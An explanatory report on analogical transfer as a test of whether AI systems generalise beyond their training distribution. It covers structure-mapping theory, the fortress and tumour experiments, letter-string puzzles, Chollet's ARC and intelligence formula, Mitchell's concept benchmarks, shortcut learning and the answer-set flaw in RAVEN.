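# Analogical transfer as a test of generalisation beyond the training distribution

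## What are analogical transfer and the training distribution?

Analogical transfer is the use of a relation learned in one situation to deal with another that looks different. For example, a student might use their knowledge of how pressure drives water through a pipe to work out what a battery does in a circuit. The familiar situation is the source of the analogy and the new one is its target. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use analogical transfer as a test because a system that solves problems like those in its training data may have learned something much narrower than its makers intended. One way to find out is to give the system a problem that involves the same relation but looks different. Such tests range from puzzles about strings of letters to the coloured grids of the ARC benchmarks. They use ideas from psychology about what an analogy is and from machine learning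 about what counts as familiar.

### Structure-mapping

Two things are analogous when the same relation holds within each, even if they have little else in common. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) illustrates this with arithmetic. In 3:6::2:4, the second number of each pair is twice the first. The same is true in 3:6::200:400, so that analogy is just as good, even though 3 resembles 2 more than it resembles 200.

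Gentner sorted what a person knows about a situation into kinds of statement. An attribute describes one object (the sun is yellow). A relation links two or more objects (the planet revolves around the sun). A higher-order relation links statements, often as cause and effect (the sun attracts the planet, which causes the planet to revolve around it). To interpret an analogy, a person pairs the objects of the source with those of the target, discards the attributes and tries to carry the relations across. People are more likely to carry over a relation that belongs to a connected system than one that stands alone, and Gentner named this preference the systematicity principle.

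Gentner's main example was Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system, in which the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet.

| Solar system | Kind of statement | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is at a distance from the planet | Relation | The nucleus is at a distance from the electron |
| The sun attracts the planet | Relation | The nucleus attracts the electron |
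| The planet revolves around the sun | Relation | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Relation | The nucleus is more massive than the electron |
| The attraction causes the revolving | Higher-order relation | The attraction causes the revolving |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | Relation | Does not carry over |
| The sun is yellow | Attribute | Does not carry over |

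"More massive than" and "hotter than" have the same logical form, yet only mass carries over. The reason lies in the equations of motion. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of sun and planet, *a*₁ and *a*₂ their accelerations, *R* the distance between them and *G* the gravitational constant, the force between them is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *R*² = *m*₁*a*₁ = *m*₂*a*₂.

Mass, distance, attraction and motion constrain one another here. Make the planet heavier than the sun and the sun would have to revolve around the planet. Temperature appears nowhere. The atom has equations of the same shape, with electric charges in place of masses in the formula for the attraction. Gentner did not suppose that people need to know any of this; a vague sense that force, mass and motion hang together is often enough. (Nor does a good analogy guarantee a true conclusion. Physicists gave up electrons in planetary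 orbits long ago.)

If two things share both attributes and relations, like our solar system and another with a yellow sun, the comparison is a literal similarity. Gentner treated the difference between literal similarity and analogy as a matter of degree. If two things share only attributes, like a sunflower and the sun, the resemblance is mere appearance and supports few conclusions.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, counted a feature as structural if it affects whether a problem's solution works, and as surface otherwise, regardless of its logical form. A feature can therefore be structural under one definition and surface under the other, but Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports a consensus on the core of the theory, which is that people align like relations and match objects by the roles they play in those relations.

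### The fortress and the tumour

People may not make such mappings even when it would help them. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students at the University of Michigan a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor cannot operate on a stomach tumour and wants to destroy it with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution, which very few people think of, is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

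Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all laid with mines that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together. The general corresponds to the doctor, the army to the rays and the fortress to the tumour, so the story contains the answer.

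In the first experiment, the students had the story in front of them and were told to use it as a hint. All ten who read it found the converging rays (three after a further reminder), while none of the ten who read no story did. A larger experiment used printed booklets so that no experimenter could prompt anyone. Counting partial versions of the solution, 76% of those who read the fortress story succeeded, compared with 8% of those who read no story. Gick and Holyoak also tried a story in which the general splits the army in the same way, but to stage a parade that the whole country can see. Of those who read this story, 49% succeeded. More than half of the benefit therefore remained when the solutions matched but the problems did not, and the rest depended on a closer match between the two situations.

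The most cited result came from an experiment in which Gick and Holyoak removed the hint. Students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, believing they were in a memory experiment, and then tried to solve the tumour problem. The solution was found by 11 of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, but by only 3 of the 15 who were not, and questionnaire answers suggest that perhaps only one of those three had used the story. The groups were small, but poor memory cannot explain the difference, since both recalled the story equally well. When Gick and Holyoak left out the irrelevant stories, 43% of those who read the fortress story solved the problem before the hint, and 76% had solved it by the end. Holyoak and Koh summarise this line of work with approximate solution rates of 10% with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and 75% with both. The difference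 between the first two rates suggests that perhaps one person in five made the connection unaided. Even this may be an overestimate, because participants given two tasks in a row can guess that the tasks are related.

Reading a second analogous story makes transfer more likely. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), some participants read about the general and about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw their buckets of water at a blaze all at once, then wrote down how the stories were alike. They found the converging-rays solution more often than people who had read one such story and an unrelated one, both before the hint and in total. The better they described the common idea, the more likely they were to succeed.

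Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether comparing two stories helps more than just reading them. They gave two groups of 19 students both stories and asked only one group to compare them. Before the hint, 47% of those who compared the stories solved the tumour problem, against 16% of those who did not. After the hint the totals were 68% and 74%, so comparing seems to have helped people notice that the stories were relevant but not to have helped them use the stories. When the problem came a week after the stories, or after half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, neither group beat the 10% baseline without a hint. Unprompted transfer after a week returned only when students were given three stories, pointed questions about them and a slightly reworded problem.

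These results distinguish several steps that people usually group together as "seeing an analogy". The first is retrieval, which here means remembering the general's story while thinking about the doctor's problem. The second is mapping, which pairs the fortress with the tumour and the army with the rays. The third is inference, which turns the general's plan into one for the doctor. That plan may need adapting, because an army can split up but a single ray machine cannot, so the solver has to think of using several. Finally, the person may keep a schema, a general idea such as "where one large force cannot get through, send small ones by many routes", which they can apply to the next problem even if they don't remember the general. If someone fails at first but succeeds after a hint, they can map and infer, and their initial failure was one of retrieval.

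Retrieval depends heavily on surface resemblance. Gentner describes a 2015 study in which Trench and Minervino asked people to argue a case by analogy with popular films they had seen. 70% used the film when the case resembled it on the surface as well as in its relations, compared with 30% when the surface differed. Surface resemblance also separates near transfer, to a setting that looks much like the source, from far transfer, to one that shares little with it except structure. Going from the general's problem to the doctor's is far transfer. Holyoak and Koh tested a nearer case with students who had read about the tumour problem in a textbook three to seven days earlier. They asked the students how to mend the filament of a sealed lightbulb with a laser that would shatter the glass at full strength. With no hint, 81% proposed using several weak lasers from different directions, compared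 with 10% of students whose textbooks lacked the problem. Holyoak and Koh thought the most likely reason for the high rate was that lasers are much more like X-rays than soldiers are. But the textbook had also explained the solution with illustrations, and the class had discussed it, so similarity may not be the only reason.

### Letter strings and Copycat

Stories about armies are hard to use for testing a computer program because they depend so much on background knowledge. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised analogy problems that require little knowledge beyond the alphabet. For example, if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, because they take the change to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Hofstadter and a doctoral student, Melanie Mitchell, developed a program called Copycat to solve such problems. It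 has a small set of concepts, including "successor", "last" and "group", and many small processes that propose ways to group the letters and match the strings until the program settles on one interpretation. These processes are partly random, so different runs can produce different answers.

If abc changes to abd, ijl is not the only defensible answer for how ijk should change. The rule "replace the last letter with d" gives ijd, and the rule "replace every c with d" leaves ijk as it was. Both rules fit the change from abc to abd. Someone who prefers ijl has described c by its role in the string, as the last letter, and d by its relation to c, as the next letter in the alphabet. This is an example of the preference for relations over attributes that Gentner describes.

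Hofstadter's school and Gentner's nevertheless disagreed about how analogy works. According to *Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy* (Ichien, Liu and colleagues, 2023), Hofstadter and others regarded analogy as a kind of high-level perception, in which describing a situation is inseparable from matching it to another. Their critics held that a general matching process works on descriptions that perception has already supplied. Given the string iijjkk, for example, someone who sees six letters will change the last one and answer iijjkl, while someone who sees three pairs will answer iijjll. Most of the effort in reaching the second answer goes into seeing the pairs.

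In a letter-string problem, the source appears beside the target, so the problem tests mapping and inference but not retrieval, the step where the Michigan students did badly.

### Training distributions

The training distribution of a machine-learning model, *P*, is the range of examples, with their frequencies, from which its training data came. Researchers usually test a model by holding back some examples from *P* during training and seeing how many it gets right. Ichien and colleagues note that people who train networks on one type of analogy problem generally rely on this method, and assume that training and test items are independent samples from the same unknown distribution.

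Held-out testing is a sound way to measure accuracy on the training distribution *P*. Let *A*(*P*) be the probability that the model correctly answers an item drawn at random from *P*. The score on *n* held-out items estimates *A*(*P*) with a standard error of at most 1/(2√*n*), so with a thousand items the standard error is under two percentage points. But if another distribution *Q* is made up of items that *P* would almost never yield, *A*(*Q*) may be anything from 0 to 1, whatever *A*(*P*) is. Out-of-distribution testing uses items from such a *Q*, which differ systematically from those the training distribution would produce. Held-out items are also new to the model, but they are new examples of a familiar kind.

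In the letter-string problems, 23 runs of three consecutive letters end before z, from abc to wxy. Pairing each run as a source with each of the other 22 as a target, always with the successor rule, gives 506 problems. Suppose someone trains a small model on 400 of these, picked at random, and tests it on the other 106. A model that has learned the rule will get all 106 right, but so, almost certainly, will a model that ignores the source and has learned 23 separate facts (ijk goes to ijl, pqr goes to pqs, and so on), because each test target is likely to have appeared in training with a different source.

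The distribution can be changed while the rule stays the same. For example, the model could be given ijklm, for which the answer is ijkln, or iijjkk. The 23 facts do not cover these strings, but the rule does if they are read in a suitable way. A more drastic change is to reorder the alphabet so that it begins m, t, b, q, f, z. Then mtb becomes mtq, and bqf must become bqz, while an answer of bqg would follow the ordinary alphabet. This is a counterfactual task, which changes one convention but requires the same reasoning. Researchers have since given language models problems of this sort. A wrong answer from the small model in the example would be hard to interpret, because the model has never had to read an alphabet from its input and might have failed only at that step.

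Whether an item is out-of-distribution thus depends on the model's training as much as on the item. If the 400 training problems had included doubled letters, iijjkk would be an ordinary held-out item. The experimenter can check this in the example because they chose *P*, but nobody can write down *P* for a model trained on a large part of the web.

Analogical transfer is easy to confuse with transfer learning and out-of-task testing. In transfer learning, engineers train a model on one dataset and use what it has learned to train a model for another. Combs, Lu and Bihl (2023) explain in *Transfer Learning and Analogical Inference* that this technique depends on features that the two datasets share, whereas an analogy depends on shared relations. In out-of-task testing, the task itself is new. Ichien and colleagues trained a vision model to recognise the parts of cars, then had it solve analogies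 about cars by comparing relations, with no training on analogies. Its pattern of successes and errors was closer to the human pattern than those of two networks trained directly on such problems. People who take a reasoning test are usually in a similar position, since their only training for it is the instructions.

Not every change of distribution tests analogy. If the small model has seen only lower-case letters, IJK is out-of-distribution, but the model might fail on it only because it treats I and i as unrelated symbols. All 106 held-out problems have the form of an analogy, but a model can solve them with 23 memorised facts. A test of analogical transfer beyond the training distribution needs to keep the relation the same while using a surface form that the training data would not have supplied. It also needs some assurance that the model can read the new form.

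## Why would transfer show abstraction better than accuracy on familiar items?

As the 23 memorised facts illustrate, a perfect score need not mean that a model has learned the rule. The argument for testing transfer starts from cases like this one:

1. Many different procedures give the same answers on any finite set of familiar items.
2. Only some of these procedures encode the abstraction that the items have in common.
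3. So high accuracy on familiar items cannot by itself show that a system has the abstraction.
4. When an item keeps the relation but changes the surface, procedures that encode the abstraction tend to get it right, and procedures tied to the old surface tend to get it wrong.
5. So accuracy on items of this kind is better evidence of the abstraction.

Arithmetic illustrates the first two premises. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) compares two ways to multiply. A lookup table that stores the product of every pair of single digits has 100 entries. An algorithm that adds and carries gives the same 100 products, so testing only those products could not distinguish it from the table. But the table has no answer for 34 × 182. Extending it to all pairs of numbers up to 100 would take 10,000 entries, while the algorithm would stay the same length. In Choi's terms, a system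 memorises if its description must grow with the number of answers it can give, and knows if a fixed-length description can give unlimited correct answers.

The fourth premise is the most open to doubt because it states only a tendency. How much an observer can learn from a transfer item depends on how strong that tendency is.

### How far should one answer move an observer?

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a solver works in either of two ways. It may have the table of 23 facts. Or it may find the relation in the source pair ("replace the last letter with the next one") and apply it to the target, using whatever alphabet the problem states. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new piece of evidence:

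odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result under one hypothesis ÷ chance of it under the other).

Both solvers nearly always get ijk right, so even a hundred right answers wouldn't change the odds between them. In the alphabet that begins m, t, b, q, f, z, the table has no entry for bqf, so the solver that uses it can only guess the last letter, with about a 4% chance of being right. Suppose the other solver occasionally misreads the new alphabet and so succeeds 90% of the time.

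| Result | Chance if the solver uses the relation | Chance if it uses the table | Probability, after the result, that it uses the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to ijk | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Right answer to bqf | 90% | 4% | 96% |
| Wrong answer to bqf | 10% | 96% | 9% |

The last row depends heavily on the 90%. If a solver that uses the relation could read a strange alphabet only 30% of the time, a right answer to bqf would still raise the probability to 88%, but a wrong one would lower it only to 42%. A wrong answer is weak evidence if the observer doubts that the solver can read the problem. A separate question, such as which letter follows f in the new alphabet, would help settle that doubt.

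The calculation also assumes that these are the only two possibilities. A third solver might ignore the source pair, find the last letter of the target in the printed alphabet and copy the letter to its right. It would also get reordered alphabets right 90% of the time. If the observer starts by thinking all three solvers equally likely, one right answer to bqf cuts the table's probability from 33% to 2% but leaves the other two at 49% each. More problems of the same type will never distinguish those two, but a problem with a different relation will. If mtb becomes mtt, because the last letter has changed to the one before it, then bqf should become bqq, but the copying solver will still answer bqz.

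### Why do ordinary exams work for people?

Teachers often infer understanding from familiar kinds of question, and they are usually right. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand things in few and predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake.

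Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people hold. A small set of questions is a keystone if *f*\* is the only member of *F*ₕ that answers them all correctly, so a person who passes must have the concept. Language models may have a different set of interpretations, *F*ₗ, some of which may agree with *f*\* on every keystone question but differ from it elsewhere. The questions are a valid test for models if *F*ₗ is the same as *F*ₕ, and nobody has a general reason to expect that.

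Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such departures in seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. Where the definition was right, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Some of the errors may also not reflect a poor grasp of the concept, since writing in an ABAB rhyme scheme requires knowing how words sound as well as what the scheme is. But a person who can define a rhyme scheme can normally recognise one, and these results show that we can't assume the same of every system.

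### Skill that developers can buy

The best-known case against judging machines by their skill is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or data, but that neither makes the system better at handling anything new.

Chollet uses chess as an example of built-in knowledge. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a machine would need general powers of planning and learning to play well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without them, and its makers learned little about human thought. To show how a system can gain skill from data, Chollet imagines a table that stores past situations with a good response to each. In a new situation, it copies the response from the nearest stored one. With enough examples this table could master any video game,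 but its ability to generalise would remain as slight as it was at the start. A real system, OpenAI Five, played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

A person who plays chess well had to learn how, so their skill is a sign of a general ability to learn. Chollet argues that we can't infer the same about a machine that acquired the skill in another way.

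Chollet ranks systems by how different a new situation can be before they fail. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game faces no uncertainty and does not generalise at all. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a category of tasks, such as making coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Held-out items from the training distribution test local generalisation, while far transfer is a form of extreme generalisation. In 2019 Chollet judged that deep-learning systems had reached only local generalisation.

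A situation may be new to a system but not to the people who built it. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Developers can study such problems, work out their abstract form and write the solution as code. The program then solves new problems, but the developers did the abstracting. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalisation, to situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, to situations new to both the system and its developers. For example, if a developer reads about the reordered-alphabet test and generates a million shuffled alphabets for training, the next alphabet may still be new to the model, but the developer has prepared the model for exactly that type of problem.

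### A formula for intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Over a chosen range of tasks, he calculates it as

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*K* + *E*) ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ω* | How much the person doing the measuring values the task |
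| *θ* | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| *C* | A curriculum: a course of training that brings the system to skill *θ* |
| *p*(*C*) | The probability of that curriculum; the sum covers all curricula that succeed |
| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty: how far the solution goes beyond what training required |
| *K* | Prior knowledge: the share of the solution present in the system before training |
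| *E* | Experience: the relevant new information that the system receives in training |

A system that learns a task only some of the time scores lower, because curricula that fail add nothing to the sum.

The last three quantities depend on algorithmic complexity. The complexity *H*(*s*) of a string of symbols *s* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s*, and *H*(*s*|*t*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when it has *t* to work from. Let *Sol* be the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the test, *Train* the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and *S*₀ the system before training. Then

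*GD* = *H*(*Sol* | *Train*, *S*₀) / *H*(*Sol*) and *K* = [*H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol* | *S*₀)] / *H*(*Sol*).

Chollet describes *GD* as the share of the solution that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the share it does not explain. *E* is the sum, over the steps of training, of how much each new piece of data could shorten the description of the solution, divided by *H*(*Sol*).

Suppose that *Sol* is 1,000 bits long and that 200 bits would be enough to specify it for someone who already had the training solution and the untrained system. Generalisation difficulty is then 0.2. If the system began with a tenth of the solution (*K* = 0.1) and its experience measured 0.4, the fraction is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A slower learner with the same built-in knowledge might need 0.7 of experience, giving a fraction of 0.25. A system whose developers had built in the whole solution would score close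 to zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise to.

Measuring difficulty from the shortest training solution makes sense because the simplest rule that fits the data does not always generalise best, though people often expect it to. In an example from Chollet, a program learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The short rule "true if greater than 0" fits both points but wrongly labels a third, −0.1, as false. A longer program that stores the two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Storing training data therefore does not by itself show that a system cannot generalise.

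Nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop and produce an answer. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes a common substitute, which is to compress the string and add the length of the decompression program to the length of the result, but notes that this gives only an upper bound. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows that no computable function can stay within any fixed distance of *H*.

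Gurevich also points out that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Theorists usually ignore this because changing the language alters complexities by at most a constant. But generalisation difficulty is a ratio, so adding a constant can change it greatly. If it is 1/100 in one language, and a second language makes both programs a million bits longer, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. Gurevich therefore finds the formalism unconvincing, but does not object to the idea that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for research and hoped for computable approximations. Until someone finds a good approximation, a test has to control prior knowledge, experience and novelty through its design.

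### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1, to test abstraction on unfamiliar puzzles. He made 1,000 puzzles by hand, 400 for training and 600 for evaluation, and kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. Puzzles show 3.3 pairs of coloured grids on average, and in each pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours. The solver must choose the size of the answer and get every cell right. The original rules allowed three attempts.

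Here is a small puzzle in the same format, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty cell:

```
             Input           Output

Example 1    R . . B .       . . R B .

Example 2    . B . . R       . B R . .

Example 3    R . . . . B     . . . . R B

Test         . R .           ?
             . . .
             . . .
             . B .
```

After two examples, "put the red cell in third place" fits as well as "move the red cell towards the blue one until they touch". The third example rules out the first rule, but not "slide the red cell along its row until it is next to the blue one". A solver using that row rule will fail on the test, where the two cells are in the same column. A solver that has understood "towards" and "touch" will put the red cell in the third row, directly above the blue one. A lucky guess is very unlikely because, even if the size of the answer is given,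 twelve cells and ten colours allow 10¹² different grids.

ARC's format limits experience to a handful of examples, and the variety of rules makes it hard to prepare for the hidden puzzles by practising on the public ones. To limit how much prior knowledge helps, Chollet avoided language and pictures of real things. The puzzles rely on what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to have from birth or soon after. But Chollet had no measure of each puzzle's generalisation difficulty and no evidence that ARC scores predict performance at anything else. He also warned that overlap between the puzzles might allow shortcuts.

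### Using a concept in varied contexts

Melanie Mitchell, who developed Copycat with Hofstadter, starts from concepts instead of learning efficiency. A vision system may label a photograph of the Golden Gate as a bridge, but people also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song and a bridge across the gender gap, and can use one leg as a bridge from a couch to a coffee table. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) holds that people extend a concept to such cases by analogy, and quotes Hofstadter's description of a concept as "a package of analogies". A system that recognises only photographs of bridges has at most a small part of the concept.

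On this account, the number of training examples matters as well as their variety. Matrix puzzles, in which people complete a three-by-three grid of figures, are used as intelligence tests. People take them without first practising on thousands of similar puzzles, and such practice would spoil the test. The neural networks that did well on these puzzles before 2021 had trained on tens of thousands or more. Mitchell argued that so much training defeats the purpose of the test, because abstraction means applying what one already knows to something new after seeing very little of it.

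Odouard and Mitchell applied this idea in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022). They trained two networks, MRNet and SCL, on 30,000 matrix puzzles from the RAVEN collection, then wrote new puzzles by hand about two concepts that had appeared in training. The concepts were "sameness", where something stays constant along each row, and "progression", where something increases or decreases.

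| Network | 10,000 ordinary test puzzles | 210 sameness puzzles | 80 progression puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Both networks could tell when colour stayed constant along a row, but failed a puzzle in which the constant was a match between an inner shape and the outer shape around it. SCL could follow an increase in size or number of sides, but failed an example where the number of objects increased. The drops in accuracy resemble what this report calls a transfer gap, which is accuracy on familiar items minus accuracy on matched items in a new setting, but they do not measure it cleanly because the ordinary puzzles also covered other concepts. Odouard and Mitchell believed that people would find the new puzzles fairly easy but had not yet tested anyone, so those puzzles may simply have been harder.

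Odouard and Mitchell also tried the method on a program that came second in an early ARC competition. The program had solved an ARC puzzle about moving objects to a boundary, but it solved only one of twelve new puzzles about boundaries. It solved four of fourteen puzzles about "top" and "bottom", a higher rate than its 19% on ARC as a whole. The researchers offered these results only as an illustration because there were so few puzzles.

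### What do a pass and a failure show?

Passing a transfer test shows that the system's method works on new items as well as old ones. In principle, a large enough lookup table could pass too. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this kind that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any test of that length, but few people would call it intelligent. Block used this example to argue that behaviour in a test cannot define intelligence.

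Nobody could build a complete lookup table. Choi calculates that a table for conversations of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) uses physical limits such as the age of the universe to work out how long a test a memorising machine could pass. A table for letter-string problems would also be impractically large. The alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ orderings, so a table with 23 strings for each would need nearly 10²⁸ entries. If an experimenter picks an ordering at random and the system reliably gets the answers right, the observer can rule out a complete table.

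But the copying solver described earlier fits in a few lines of code, and no number of random alphabets will expose it. Researchers have found real models using similarly simple shortcuts. To rule them out, an experimenter has to consider what the shortcuts might be and vary the relation, the symbols and the layout accordingly, since ten different kinds of change will usually reveal more than a thousand new alphabets.

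A failure is harder to interpret. The system may lack the abstraction, or it may have it and misread the new symbols. It may have found another defensible rule, such as the one that gives ijd. Or it may have failed to notice that what it knows applies, as most of the Michigan students did without a hint. Hints and reading checks can separate these explanations. If the system still fails when checks show that it can read the items and understands the instructions, the failure is much stronger evidence that it lacks the abstraction.

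Defining abstraction as success at transfer would make it depend on what a system saw in training, although it would remove some of this uncertainty. Imagine two models that use the same procedure to read a stated alphabet and apply a relation. One was trained only on the ordinary alphabet and the other on thousands of shuffled ones. A new alphabet is out-of-distribution only for the first, so the definition would credit only that model with the abstraction. Chollet's terms lead to a similar result. He holds that a sorting program proved to be correct does not generalise to new lists, since nothing about them is uncertain, yet the program encodes the idea of order. His measure concerns how a system acquires its abilities, and a system can contain an abstraction that its developers put there.

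Psychologists often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality, so they ask whether a test has construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether it measures what its makers intend. One sign of validity is that scores agree with scores on tests of similar abilities and not with those on tests of unrelated ones. One influential account, which *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces to the psychologist Samuel Messick, holds that validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to its interpretation. For transfer tests, this includes evidence that the system can read the items and the assumption that the items are new. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that irrelevant factors can raise a score as well as lower it, which makes them hard to detect. For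 example, strange symbols may lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to analogy, and practice on similar puzzles may raise it.

Mitchell's account comes closest to making transfer part of the definition, because it holds that understanding a concept requires being able to use it in varied contexts. Those contexts are unlimited, so any test can include only a few of them. Odouard and Mitchell's twelve boundary puzzles, for example, did not include boundaries between countries, friends or musical phrases.

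## How can a model score well without learning the abstraction?

The solver that copies the next letter from a printed alphabet is an invented example of a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test's items without the ability the test is meant to measure. Real neural networks learn shortcuts too. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When stars and moons could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions and not their shapes.

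This happens in four steps:

1. A cue goes with the right answer throughout the data. Here the cue is position.
2. Training adjusts the network to make fewer errors. A rule based on position removes the errors as well as a rule based on shape does, and once they are gone little pushes the network to learn anything more.
3. The test items come from the same source as the training items, so they contain the same cue.
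4. A network that uses position and a network that uses shape therefore get the same score.

Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Varying the sizes would reveal a network that counts pixels but not one that uses position. A network's design also limits which cues it can use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over an image, could not have used position in this way.

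They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scans, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. The network generalised to new patients at the same hospitals, but by a rule its makers did not intend.

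Animals also use shortcuts. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by colour, which they see poorly, were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology that a network should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. One way to check is to remove the information that the ability requires and see how much of the score remains.

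### RAVEN and its answer choices

This check exposed a serious flaw in a popular set of matrix puzzles. The psychologist John Raven introduced puzzles of this type in 1936 as the Progressive Matrices. The last panel of the grid is missing, and the person taking the test picks it from a set of choices, usually eight. For example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | small white triangle | small grey square | small black pentagon |
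| Row 2 | medium black square | medium white pentagon | medium grey hexagon |
| Row 3 | large grey triangle | large black square | ? |

Along each row, the size stays the same, the number of sides goes up by one, and white, grey and black each appear once. The answer is a large white pentagon.

In 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles of this kind in seven layouts. Some layouts have one shape in each panel and others have a grid of up to nine. To make the wrong choices, the program took the right answer and changed one attribute that a rule governed. This was quick to compute and gave wrong answers that looked plausible. For the puzzle above, it might have produced these choices:

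| Choice | Panel | What the program changed |
|---|---|---|
| A | large grey pentagon | colour |
| B | large white circle | shape |
| C | small white pentagon | size |
| D | large white triangle | shape |
| E | large white pentagon | nothing |
| F | large black pentagon | colour |
| G | medium white pentagon | size |
| H | large white square | shape |

The answer is easy to find even without the matrix. Six of the eight answer panels are large, six are white and five are pentagons, and only E is all three. Every wrong choice is a copy of the right answer with one change, so the right answer usually has the most common value of each attribute. This shortcut can fail if too many of the changes fall on the same attribute.

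*On the Use of Progressive Matrix Problems in Understanding Abstraction and Generalisation*, Spratley's 2024 doctoral thesis, describes how well networks can do on matrix puzzles without seeing the matrix, a result Spratley, Kris Ehinger and Tim Miller first published in 2020. They trained networks on the eight answer choices alone, where guessing would get about 12.5%. ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, got 83%, and their own network, Rel-Base, got 92%. People who could see the whole puzzle had averaged 84%. When the researchers gave ResNet the whole puzzle but made it score each choice separately, so that it could not compare them, it got only 34.5%.

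A blind network's score shows that the matrix is not needed to reach that score, but it does not prove that the networks in earlier studies, which could see the matrix, ignored it. Some of them may have ignored it, since they were more accurate on panels with a grid of shapes inside another shape than on panels with the grid alone, although the extra shape should make the puzzle harder. Spratley's blind ResNet shows the same pattern, scoring 81% on the grids inside a shape and 65% on the two-by-two grids alone.

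Some researchers had tested generalisation on RAVEN by training a network on one layout and testing it on another. Spratley found that a network could apparently learn to pick the most typical choice in one layout and do the same in the next, so this test might not have exposed the shortcut either. The new layout changes how the puzzle looks, as a new alphabet does in the letter-string problems, but leaves the cue in place.

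### Repairing the answers

Sheng Hu and colleagues published a repaired version, I-RAVEN (the I is for "impartial"), in 2021. Its program picks three attributes and one wrong value for each. It starts with the right answer and adds a copy with the first attribute changed, then copies both panels with the second attribute changed, then copies all four with the third changed. In the example, the choices might be every combination of large or small, white or black, and pentagon or square. Each value appears in four of the eight choices, so no choice is more typical than another.

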